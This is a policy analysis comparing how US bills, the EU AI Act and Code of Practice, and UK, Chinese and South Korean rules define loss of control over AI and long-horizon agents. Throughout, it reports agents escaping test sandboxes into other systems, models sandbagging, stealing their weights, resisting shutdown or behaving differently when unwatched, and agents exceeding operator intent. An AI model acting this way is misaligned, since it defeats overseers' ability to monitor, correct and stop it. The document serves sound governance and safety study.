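The FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control", so what developers must report depends on how the term is read. The Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) argues that any model that breaks out of its sandbox, a closed environment for testing, has evaded its developer's control. On that reading, the developer would have to report every escape within 72 hours. But few sandbox escapes would meet the stricter definition that Bengio and colleagues use. The Canary Institute is asking the sponsors to write its reading into the bill, which suggests that the current text is ambiguous.

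The same post supports broad reporting because it would force companies to build models that do not try to escape. Networked test environments always leak, so a company that had to report every escape could not just repair the sandbox each time. The post also warns that fewer reports could mean either that a company has trained its models to stop attempting escapes or that it has accidentally trained them to attempt escapes only when nobody is watching.

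The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model, even one used only inside a company, after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". An incident report alone would not be enough. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) defines imminent catastrophic risk as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. Officials would not have to wait for deaths, but they would need evidence that the model could soon cause harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. That evidence might be hard to get because, according to the Canary Institute, the bill includes no power to demand documents or investigate an incident.

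The bill would also override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The effect on loss of control would be mixed. Developers would have to report more incidents, but the bill's list of what their frameworks must contain has no equivalent to California's clause on models that circumvent oversight during internal use. The bill requires only that developers use their risk assessments in deciding whether to use a model internally.

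LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a further referral to the science committee. The bill was still pending in early September.

### Seven kinds of loss of control in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on the day that California enacted SB 53. Unlike the other texts, it defines the phrase. A "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI system does any of the following:

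- acts against its instructions or programming
- departs from rules that its designers or operators set
- changes its operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation
- goes beyond the scope that people intended for it
- pursues goals other than the intended ones
- "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms"
- "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

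The list includes most of what researchers worry about, but also many ordinary software failures. For example, a translation system that leaves out a paragraph has acted against its instructions. Only the last item mentions harm, and none requires that control be hard to regain. A lawyer could argue that "otherwise" implies a similar degree of harm in the other items, but the text contains no such requirement. Stix and colleagues would classify nearly all the cases the list covers as deviations.

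The bill would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy to collect data on how likely systems trained with more than 10^26 operations are to cause an "adverse AI incident". Such incidents include loss-of-control scenarios, weaponisation by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", which means deceiving designers or operators. Attempts also count. A broad definition is reasonable for gathering data, since testers can record minor disobedience as well as serious resistance, but in a ban it would give developers little idea of what result was acceptable.

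Developers would have to take part, and a company that deployed a system without doing so would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill does not make release depend on good results, so a company that cooperated fully could still sell a model after an alarming report. The bill's ban on deployment covers only release outside the developer's custody, although the duty to take part can begin when a company takes steps towards a training run.

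The bill also comes closest of these texts to naming long-horizon agents, in its definition of artificial superintelligence. The definition covers AI that has three characteristics or could easily be modified to have them. These are enabling software to "operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended ...", matching or exceeding human performance across most tasks, and having the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control. Being able to work alone for a month would therefore not be enough to make an agent a superintelligence, but the department would have to study such systems. Its plan for permanent oversight must analyse self-replication, scheming, autonomous decision-making and automated AI development.

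A year after introducing the bill, the senators were still asking for a vote. They wrote in a letter that recent incidents of "rogue AI agent swarms" hacking into public websites had removed lingering doubts about what agents could do to cyber infrastructure (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The House leadership had already signalled that it would not act on AI before the November elections.

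### The bill that Ted Cruz blocked

The Senate came closest to acting on September 29, 2026, the day the companies signed the White House Accord. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sought unanimous consent for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, and one objection is enough to stop a bill under that procedure. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reported two days later that Warner would continue to press for it.

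Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes a bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Senator Andy Kim, who supports the bill, said it could help people "maintain control", but he was describing its purpose, and his remark does not show that the text names loss of control.

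An earlier Warner bill, from July, defined the models it covered differently. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, it would have applied to any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety. That wording resembles Executive Order 14110. A board would have developed the tests and reassessed them periodically, so experts could have added new dangers, or left some out, without a vote in Congress.

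Cruz did not dispute that advanced AI was dangerous, but he thought the Warner bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for independent judges. He also wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and said he was working on a catastrophic-risk bill with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) had described a Senate negotiators' draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. But *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on the morning of Cruz's objection that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

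### Shutdown orders, bans and hazard levels

The AI Kill Switch Act would require large companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their models, including agents, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the bill, gives "a loss-of-control event or catastrophic harm" as examples of such incidents in its statement *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, according to Yona, a legal writer at FindLaw. Lieu was still promoting it in September, and it has not become law.

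The bill regulates the company's means of control, so nobody has to decide in advance which skills make a model dangerous. This is one advantage of the approach, because researchers disagree about those skills. But a shutdown switch at the developer's data centre would be of limited use against a model that had copied itself to someone else's computers. The shutdown order would come only after an incident, and the duty is most useful for preventing an incident from becoming a full loss of control.

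The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and it would pause advanced AI development. A ban on precursors is at least logically sound, because it would apply while people could still enforce it. But choosing traits that current systems do not already have is difficult, and the magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise existing AI. The bill has not become law either. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

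*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* is a short policy outline from November 2026, not a bill, and it names no sponsor. It proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies set graded hazard levels for "weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and loss of control", along with the safeguards each level requires. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies and check the safeguards while models were still in development.

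The outline is unusual in giving loss of control the same standing as weapons and hacking, and in requiring the government to define how much risk is too much, a threshold SB 53 leaves to the companies. Its models are nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels. Officials can classify a nuclear site largely by how much radioactive material it holds, but nobody has an equivalent quantity for loss of control, so the agencies would have a lot of work to do. Critics complain that the necessary metrics do not exist.

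### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

OpenAI has asked Congress for a longer list of risks than most legislators have proposed. Its blueprint for federal legislation, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), came out on June 2, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It calls on companies to evaluate their models for cyber and CBRN risks, loss of control, misalignment and progress towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI describes recursive self-improvement as AI speeding up AI development, and sees early signs of it in current systems.

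Listing loss of control and misalignment separately makes sense, since a misaligned model may still be controllable. Recursive self-improvement is the more distinctive addition, because neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act includes it in its definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI suggests that it may become the defining governance challenge of the coming decade, because it affects whether people can still understand and guide AI. OpenAI also says that policymakers have no reliable way to measure it.

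The blueprint proposes limited powers to address the dangers it lists. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. Incident reporting would cover "deployed models", which seems to exclude an agent that escapes control inside the company before release, although the blueprint does call for periodic outside assessments of highly capable internal deployments. The blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI would be subject to the resulting law, so it had an interest in these choices. That makes its request for scrutiny of loss of control more notable, but it is also a reason to read the enforcement provisions carefully.

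Anthropic circulated its own bill privately in Congress, and Politico published the text on October 16, 2026. The Next Web reported that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, and that evaluators would need no licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would override some state laws, though Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The bill's usefulness against an autonomous agent would depend on what counts as a catastrophic risk and how quickly a court could act. If an agent had broken out of a test environment but done little damage so far, the government would have difficulty showing such a risk, even if the developer could not find the agent.

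## Which capabilities do the European Union and the United Kingdom name?

The European Union has a longer and more detailed list of dangers than any of the American texts. Its Code of Practice lists loss of control alongside weapons, hacking and manipulation, and separately mentions autonomy, long-horizon planning and self-replication. The United Kingdom has no such list in law, but a government institute tests frontier models for many of the same dangers when developers agree. In November 2026, a committee of MPs identified ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety.

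### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". A risk is systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer through the businesses that build on a model to the people who use their products. The effect can come from the model's reach, or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown. The threshold therefore rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model that met it in 2024 might not meet it today.

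In practice the Act relies on a compute threshold. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the amount in California's law. The developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. An annex to the Act lists the criteria it should consider, including the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use. This is the closest EU law comes to a rule triggered by autonomy, though autonomy is only one of several criteria.

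Developers of these models must evaluate them, above all before first release, and conduct adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* has the text). As for what to look for, the Act gives its examples in the preamble. The European Commission's *Recital 110* is an explanatory paragraph, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties of its own. It mentions risks that international approaches had already identified:

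- intentional misuse, or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent"
- CBRN weapons, including lower barriers to designing or acquiring them
- offensive cyber capabilities
- the use of tools, including control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harmful bias and discrimination.

The recital ties control to alignment, though one can exist without the other. Unlike President Biden's 2023 order, it does not limit the control problem to deception.

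The Act has no separate category for AI agents, and none of its articles sets rules specifically for them. The European Commission says in its guidance that the term has no legal definition, but that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and also count as an AI system. The rules for both therefore apply, which avoids arguments over whether a product is an agent.

### How the Code defines loss of control

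The details are in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on July 10, 2025. The Code's part on systemic risk, which the Future of Life Institute has copied online as the *Safety & Security Chapter*, names the dangers in an appendix. Developers who sign the Code must always assess four of these dangers, as CSET emphasises, and must also look for others.

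Three of the four entries mainly concern what a model enables people to do. The CBRN entry covers attacks and accidents that a model enables, for instance by making it easier for malicious people to acquire a weapon. The cyber offence entry covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, and the harmful manipulation entry covers distorting what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

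The Code defines loss of control, which does not require a malicious person, as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This is broader than the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Under the Code, losing any one of the three abilities is enough, so an agent that always stopped on command but resisted every correction would qualify. Control also only has to become unreliable. An agent that obeyed nine out of ten shutdown commands would qualify, even though its operators could easily regain control by repeating the command. The Code mentions harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse as something that can contribute to making a risk systemic, but does not require it.

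The Code's definition does not specify how reliable control must be, so two developers could test the same agent, measure the same rate of failed shutdowns and reach opposite conclusions about whether the risk was acceptable. Carlucci and colleagues complain that the definition is too incomplete for consistent oversight, which seems fair on this point.

The entry also suggests where loss of control may come from:

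- misalignment with human intent or values
- self-reasoning, which includes a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested
- self-replication and self-improvement
- deception, resistance to changes in its goals, and power-seeking
- creating or improving other AI systems autonomously.

Nearly all of these fit active loss of control much better than passive. In a passive case, a bank might let agents run its lending until no employee could take the work back. It might still be able to switch the agents off, but then it could not lend. A lawyer could argue that the bank had lost the ability to "direct" the model, but the Code puts the duty on the model's developer, who would have difficulty knowing how much a particular bank depends on it.

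### Autonomy and long-horizon planning in the Code's appendix

Appendix 1 also lists sources of systemic risk, which it separates more carefully than most policy texts do into 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 "affordances" and other factors. An affordance is something a model's setting allows it to do, such as rent computers or operate machinery. The division closely matches capability, propensity and opportunity, the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues consider necessary for loss of control. Eight of the 14 capabilities are directly relevant to long-horizon agents.

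| List in Appendix 1 | Entries that bear most on long-horizon agents |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Operating autonomously; learning new tasks; long-horizon planning, forecasting or strategising; self-reasoning; evading human oversight; self-replication, self-improvement or changing its own environment; automating AI research and development; using tools |
| Propensities | Misalignment with human intent; unreliable performance; lawlessness; harmful resistance to goal modification, or power-seeking; colluding with other AI systems |
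| Affordances and other factors | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems; level of human oversight; weak infrastructure security; vulnerability to theft or leakage of the model; interactions with other AI systems |

The Code defines "lawlessness" as acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties of a person in a similar position, or to the legally protected interests of those affected. This definition is useful for assessing agents because the question would be whether the agent took reasonable care, which a tester can examine without deciding whether the agent intended anything. SB 53's entry on unsupervised crime, by contrast, can depend on intent.

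The lists also cover much of what went wrong with the long-running model that OpenAI described in 2026. Forgetting instructions during a long session is a form of unreliable performance, and repeatedly trying to get round a restriction could be misalignment with human intent. The closest entry to how long an agent runs without anyone checking on it is "level of human oversight", but no entry mentions that length of time itself.

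These entries have less force than the four specified risks. The Code treats them as possible sources for developers to consider when identifying risks, and a model faces no extra rules for having one of them. For example, the Code lists long-horizon agency, but a developer does not have to restrict an agent just because it can plan for a week. The developer has to consider what could go wrong as a result and decide whether that would be loss of control, which the Code requires developers to assess, or another systemic risk, such as a major accident or damage to critical infrastructure.

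### Testing the model as an agent

The chapter covers models, not whole AI systems, but the assessment should still include, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the software into which someone may integrate the model and the computing resources available to it when it runs. Otherwise, the assessment could leave out the tools and software that make a model an agent. Evaluations must also match the model's expected use. If a company plans to sell a model as a coding agent with command-line access, it should test the model with equivalent access.

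Testers must also minimise the risk that a model deceives them, for example by "sandbagging" (deliberately performing below its ability). The glossary lists AI models as possible insider threats, alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies, and gives a model stealing its own weights as an example.

The Code also covers internal deployment. Signatories must manage risk throughout a model's life, including during development, and their frameworks must take account of models they are only developing or using themselves. They run lighter evaluations at trigger points, which they may define by time, training compute, user access, the computation a model uses when it runs, or its affordances. A company could, but need not, require a new evaluation when it lets an existing model work for three days instead of three hours. Signatories must complete the full assessment at least before they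 put a model on the market, and a model that never leaves the company may never reach that point.

Developers also write their own criteria for acceptable risk. They must justify these criteria, describe the safeguards for each tier of risk, and estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier any of their models has reached. These requirements are stricter than those in SB 53, which also leaves thresholds to the companies, but the EU has not specified how much risk of losing control is unacceptable.

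### What signing the Code means

Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, which is mandatory (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The page lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Many of the others are unlikely to have a model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter matters for only a few of them. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

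Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that Meta declined to sign the Code, and the Commission's list of signatories includes none of the major Chinese developers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means. If Meta offers a model with systemic risk in Europe, it must still assess and reduce that risk. But it has not committed to the Code's definition of loss of control. If it used a narrower one, the AI Office would have to argue from the Act itself, which mentions control problems only in its preamble.

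In a statement published with the chapter, the chairs said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the rules on systemic risk. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or consider criteria based on capability. A compute threshold that covers hundreds of ordinary models would leave a small office with little time for each one.

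### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. When the Commission announced this, it named cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights as risks that developers of the most advanced models must address, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). That summary did not include CBRN weapons, which appear on almost every American list and remain in the Code.

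The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), whereas the Code's chairs had wanted 100 in its AI safety unit alone.

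The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their specific duties. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which might be important for internal deployment because outsiders can rarely see how models are used inside a company.

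In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to get their advanced models under control and said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" them in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before. A recall would be a serious penalty for a commercial model, but it would do little about a model that a company in California uses only internally, because that model would not be on the European market.

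The first dispute over the limits of the Act concerns agents. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, and the AI Office sent both companies requests after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Euronews first reported this in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has said the office's questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. But lawyers told reporters that the Act's exemption for research covers testing.

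If the lawyers are right, the Act would require a developer to test a model for loss of control before release, but might not apply if the model escaped during the test. The Code's commitment to manage risk during development would cover only the companies that signed it, and the Commission could enforce it only as far as the Act allows. Virkkunen considers the existing rules perfectly adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The rules may be adequate for agents already on the market, but whether they are adequate before release depends on how far the exemption extends.

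### What the UK's institute studies

The Code's chairs cited Britain as an example when they asked for more staff in Brussels. They wrote that its AI Security Institute had recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, even though it "does not even have regulation to enforce". The British government founded the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, to test advanced models and study their risks.

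Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, changed the institute's name in February 2025. The government's announcement emphasised risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also created a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The headline examples were all misuse risks and did not include loss of control.

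It stayed in the research programme after the renaming, however. The institute's May 2025 research agenda covers autonomous systems, cyber misuse, dual-use science and criminal misuse, as well as work on keeping AI systems under control. By then the institute had also released RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers.

Unlike the EU's list, the institute's research agenda places no obligations on developers. It sets out what the institute's staff work on, and they can add a new danger within weeks, without legal review or a vote. The institute cannot demand a model, and a company that refuses access breaks no law. Some companies did refuse in the early days. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the previous year's summit (Rowe, in *MPs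 on AI*). The institute depends on the goodwill of companies that it might one day help to regulate, and Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described it as on a "delicate path" by October 2026 as calls for regulation grew.

### A minister's description of long-horizon agents

The British government made its plainest statement about agents on September 7, 2026, when Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, reported to Parliament on the summer's incidents. Narayan (2026) wrote in *Artificial intelligence update* that in each incident, people gave an agent a task and left it to work "over hours or days" with little or no further involvement. The agents alone decided how to proceed and took "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended". The AI Security Institute had itself reported one of the incidents.

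This describes a long-horizon agent more directly than anything in the EU Code, where the same idea is spread over several entries. It also does not require malice or deception, so it would cover an agent that did damage through excessive persistence. But it is part of a ministerial update and gives nobody a duty to assess or report such behaviour.

Three days before the statement, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had asked Narayan in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. A week after the statement, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinated AI regulation. That report is mainly about discrimination,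 privacy and redress, the kinds of harm that the renamed institute had moved away from.

### Harms and containment in the Commons committee report

The most thorough criticism is in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 18, 2026). The committee opened its inquiry in October by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of the big developers. It warns that risks from "misuse, loss of control, cyber-attacks and other harms" may outpace people's ability to understand, monitor and reduce them. The committee names loss of control as a separate danger, which the government's 2025 announcement did not do.

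The first of the committee's ten gaps is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by researchers, to decide which risks society should accept. Britain has no equivalent of the EU Code's list of four dangers, but a British law that set thresholds would go further than the Code, which lets each developer propose how much of each danger is tolerable. Such a law would be difficult to write because, while a minister can say how many deaths would make an accident unacceptable, it is much less obvious what number to attach to an agent's tendency to ignore instructions.

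The committee discusses containment under the fourth gap, insufficient controls on internal deployment and training before release. It points to agents that have broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards, and calls for "enforceable containment" in the chapter's heading. This focus is sensible, because a rule that begins at release would miss an agent that escapes during testing. Lawyers also doubt that the EU's rules apply before release. A British containment duty could cover that period explicitly, but only for companies that British law reaches. The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese firms, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models.

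Other gaps would affect autonomous agents even without an agreed definition of loss of control. The committee found no statutory power to access models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to restrict or halt deployment. It notes that the AI Security Institute "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when government and company safety assessments differ. If the institute found that a new model resisted shutdown and the developer disagreed, the developer could still release it.

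The committee suggests five approaches that may all be necessary: targeted laws against known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm depends least on a list of named dangers. It could cover an agent whose dangerous behaviour no drafter had anticipated, just as a manufacturer can be liable for a defect that no regulation mentions. However, a developer might learn what the duty required only after something had gone wrong, so the committee's call for defined thresholds matters here too.

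The government has not committed to any of this. In September, eight weeks before the report appeared, Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". By convention, a government has two months to answer a select committee, so its formal response is due in January 2027.

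## Which capabilities do China, South Korea and other governments name?

China's main guidance on AI safety covers both weapons of mass destruction and AI that escapes human control, but companies are not legally required to follow it. South Korea's binding law on advanced models names neither danger. Most other governments with rules on general-purpose AI focus on how people use it. A few address loss of control, but their wordings differ so much that the same agent could break one government's rule and comply with another's.

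### Two meanings of "loss of control" in China's framework

China released its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 on September 15, 2025, a year after the first version. The government drafted it with research organisations, professional institutions and leading companies, according to *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025). Its publishers were the country's computer emergency response centre and TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI. Both work under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator of the internet, data and AI.

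The framework has three categories of risk: those inherent in the technology, those arising from its applications, and those that affect society more widely. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that the risks include biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, the misuse of open-source models, and the loss of human control. The framework lists nearly thirty risks in all, including falling demand for labour and emotional dependence on chatbots.

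According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the regulator published the framework in Chinese and English. The official English text uses "loss of control" for two different dangers. One is "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, explain that AI systems may give extremists and terrorists access to this knowledge. The state would then lose control of the knowledge, even though the model may do exactly what its user asks. Other governments call a similar danger CBRN uplift.

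The phrase also refers to AI systems that escape human control. An appendix of principles for trustworthy AI puts this danger first and calls for a human control system at "critical stages", so that people keep the final decision. It also suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

Counting how often the phrase appears will therefore overstate how much attention the framework gives to runaway AI. The proposed remedies show more clearly which danger each passage is about. For weapons knowledge, the framework calls for developers to exclude sensitive material from training data, which would do little about an agent that ignores an order to stop. A one-click shutdown might stop that agent, but it would not help if a terrorist had already read the weapons instructions.

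Even without the weapons entry, the 2025 version gives human control more prominence than its predecessor did, because it adds preventing loss of control as a governance principle. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" because the core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates. Both were writing in Chinese explainers of the framework, so they had reason to present it favourably, but their comments also show how specialists close to the process expect others to read it.

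The framework is less specific about long-horizon agents. Its scheme for grading risks uses a system's level of intelligence, the nature of its application and the scale of its use. The scheme has five levels, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. None of these factors directly measures how long an agent works without supervision or what it can access, though sector regulators are meant to adapt the scheme and could add such a measure. The term "critical stages" also leaves a lot to interpretation when an agent takes thousands of small steps and nobody knows beforehand which will matter.

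### What Chinese law requires

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups the Chinese framework with the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 as policies that explicitly address loss of control. The grouping fairly describes their content, but the Chinese framework is guidance, while the other two are laws.

China's binding rules mainly address concerns other than dangerous capabilities. The August 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI require companies to register a public-facing model with regulators and pass a security assessment before release if the model could influence public opinion or mobilise society. Companies must show that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is adequately reliable. A company could pass by showing that its chatbot handled political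 questions acceptably, without testing whether the model could copy itself. A model used only inside the company might not need an assessment.

A technical standard from April 2025 gives more detailed criteria for these assessments, with 31 risk categories covering content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. The Cybersecurity Law, amended in October 2025, now includes language on monitoring and assessing AI risks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese regulation mostly targets harmful content and security problems. They want regulators to require evaluations for catastrophic risk and to require developers to commit in advance to specific safeguards for each level of dangerous capability.

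They find more support for this in China's emergency planning. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that the country should set up monitoring, early warning and emergency response to guarantee AI's "safety, reliability and controllability". Two months earlier, a new national emergency plan had listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the authorities take catastrophic AI risk seriously. That seems right, but the list doesn't show which catastrophe the authorities have in mind. TC260's emergency guidelines for generative AI, for example, cover AI-generated cyberattacks, tampering with models and hidden backdoors, all of which can happen while people remain in control.

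Some Chinese organisations have voluntarily gone further. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a risk framework with "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. It includes thresholds for cyber offence, biological threats and loss of control. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, promised to assess their models before release and to check their alignment. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking skills but has not published the results.

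Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. Some evidence supports this, as TC260 published a draft plan for technical standards four months after the first framework, and ten days after the second it invited organisations to help write a risk-grading standard. They also think the framework is mainly for a domestic audience, since officials released it at a national cybersecurity event rather than at the UN meetings a week later. However, the finished standards they mention concern labels on AI-generated content. Control over content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and quick progress there doesn't show that a rule on loss of control will come as quickly.

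### South Korea's law and its institute

South Korea has done more than China to bind developers of advanced models, but it has named fewer catastrophic dangers. Its Framework Act on AI took effect in January 2026. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that, of the jurisdictions studied, only the EU and South Korea had economy-wide laws in force that required model developers to assess risks. The Korean provisions refer to risk in general and to critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability. They do not mention CBRN weapons or loss of control.

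A decree under South Korea's Act sets a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, the same as California's. A model must also be state of the art and meet a severity test to fall in the regulated class. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so the EU would presume that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, while South Korea would leave it outside the regulated class.

A general duty to assess risk, like the duty to prevent harm that British MPs suggested, can cover dangers that are not listed. A Korean developer could reasonably decide that an agent which resists correction threatens critical infrastructure, and assess it accordingly. But another developer might test only for the dangers listed in the law, and officials would then have less basis in the Act for objecting than if it listed loss of control.

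The mandate of South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control, but the law that binds companies does not name it. The institute has no enforcement powers, so a finding that a model resisted shutdown would not alone oblige the developer to change anything.

Neither the Act nor the decree creates a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. The nearest equivalent is a set of voluntary guidelines in which the financial regulator asks only financial companies to report immediately when an AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk "has occurred or may occur", in the wording of Schwab and colleagues. Most reporting rules apply only after harm has occurred, but under these guidelines a bank whose trading agent had begun to ignore limits could report it before losing any money. When Schwab and colleagues were writing in the summer of 2026, the government was consulting on a further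 notice for operators above the compute threshold, which might close part of the gap.

### How the twenty-jurisdiction mapping works

Schwab and colleagues studied the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). They call these "AI middle-powers", meaning places that influence how people use AI but do not host a frontier developer. The sample excludes the United States and China because they host frontier developers.

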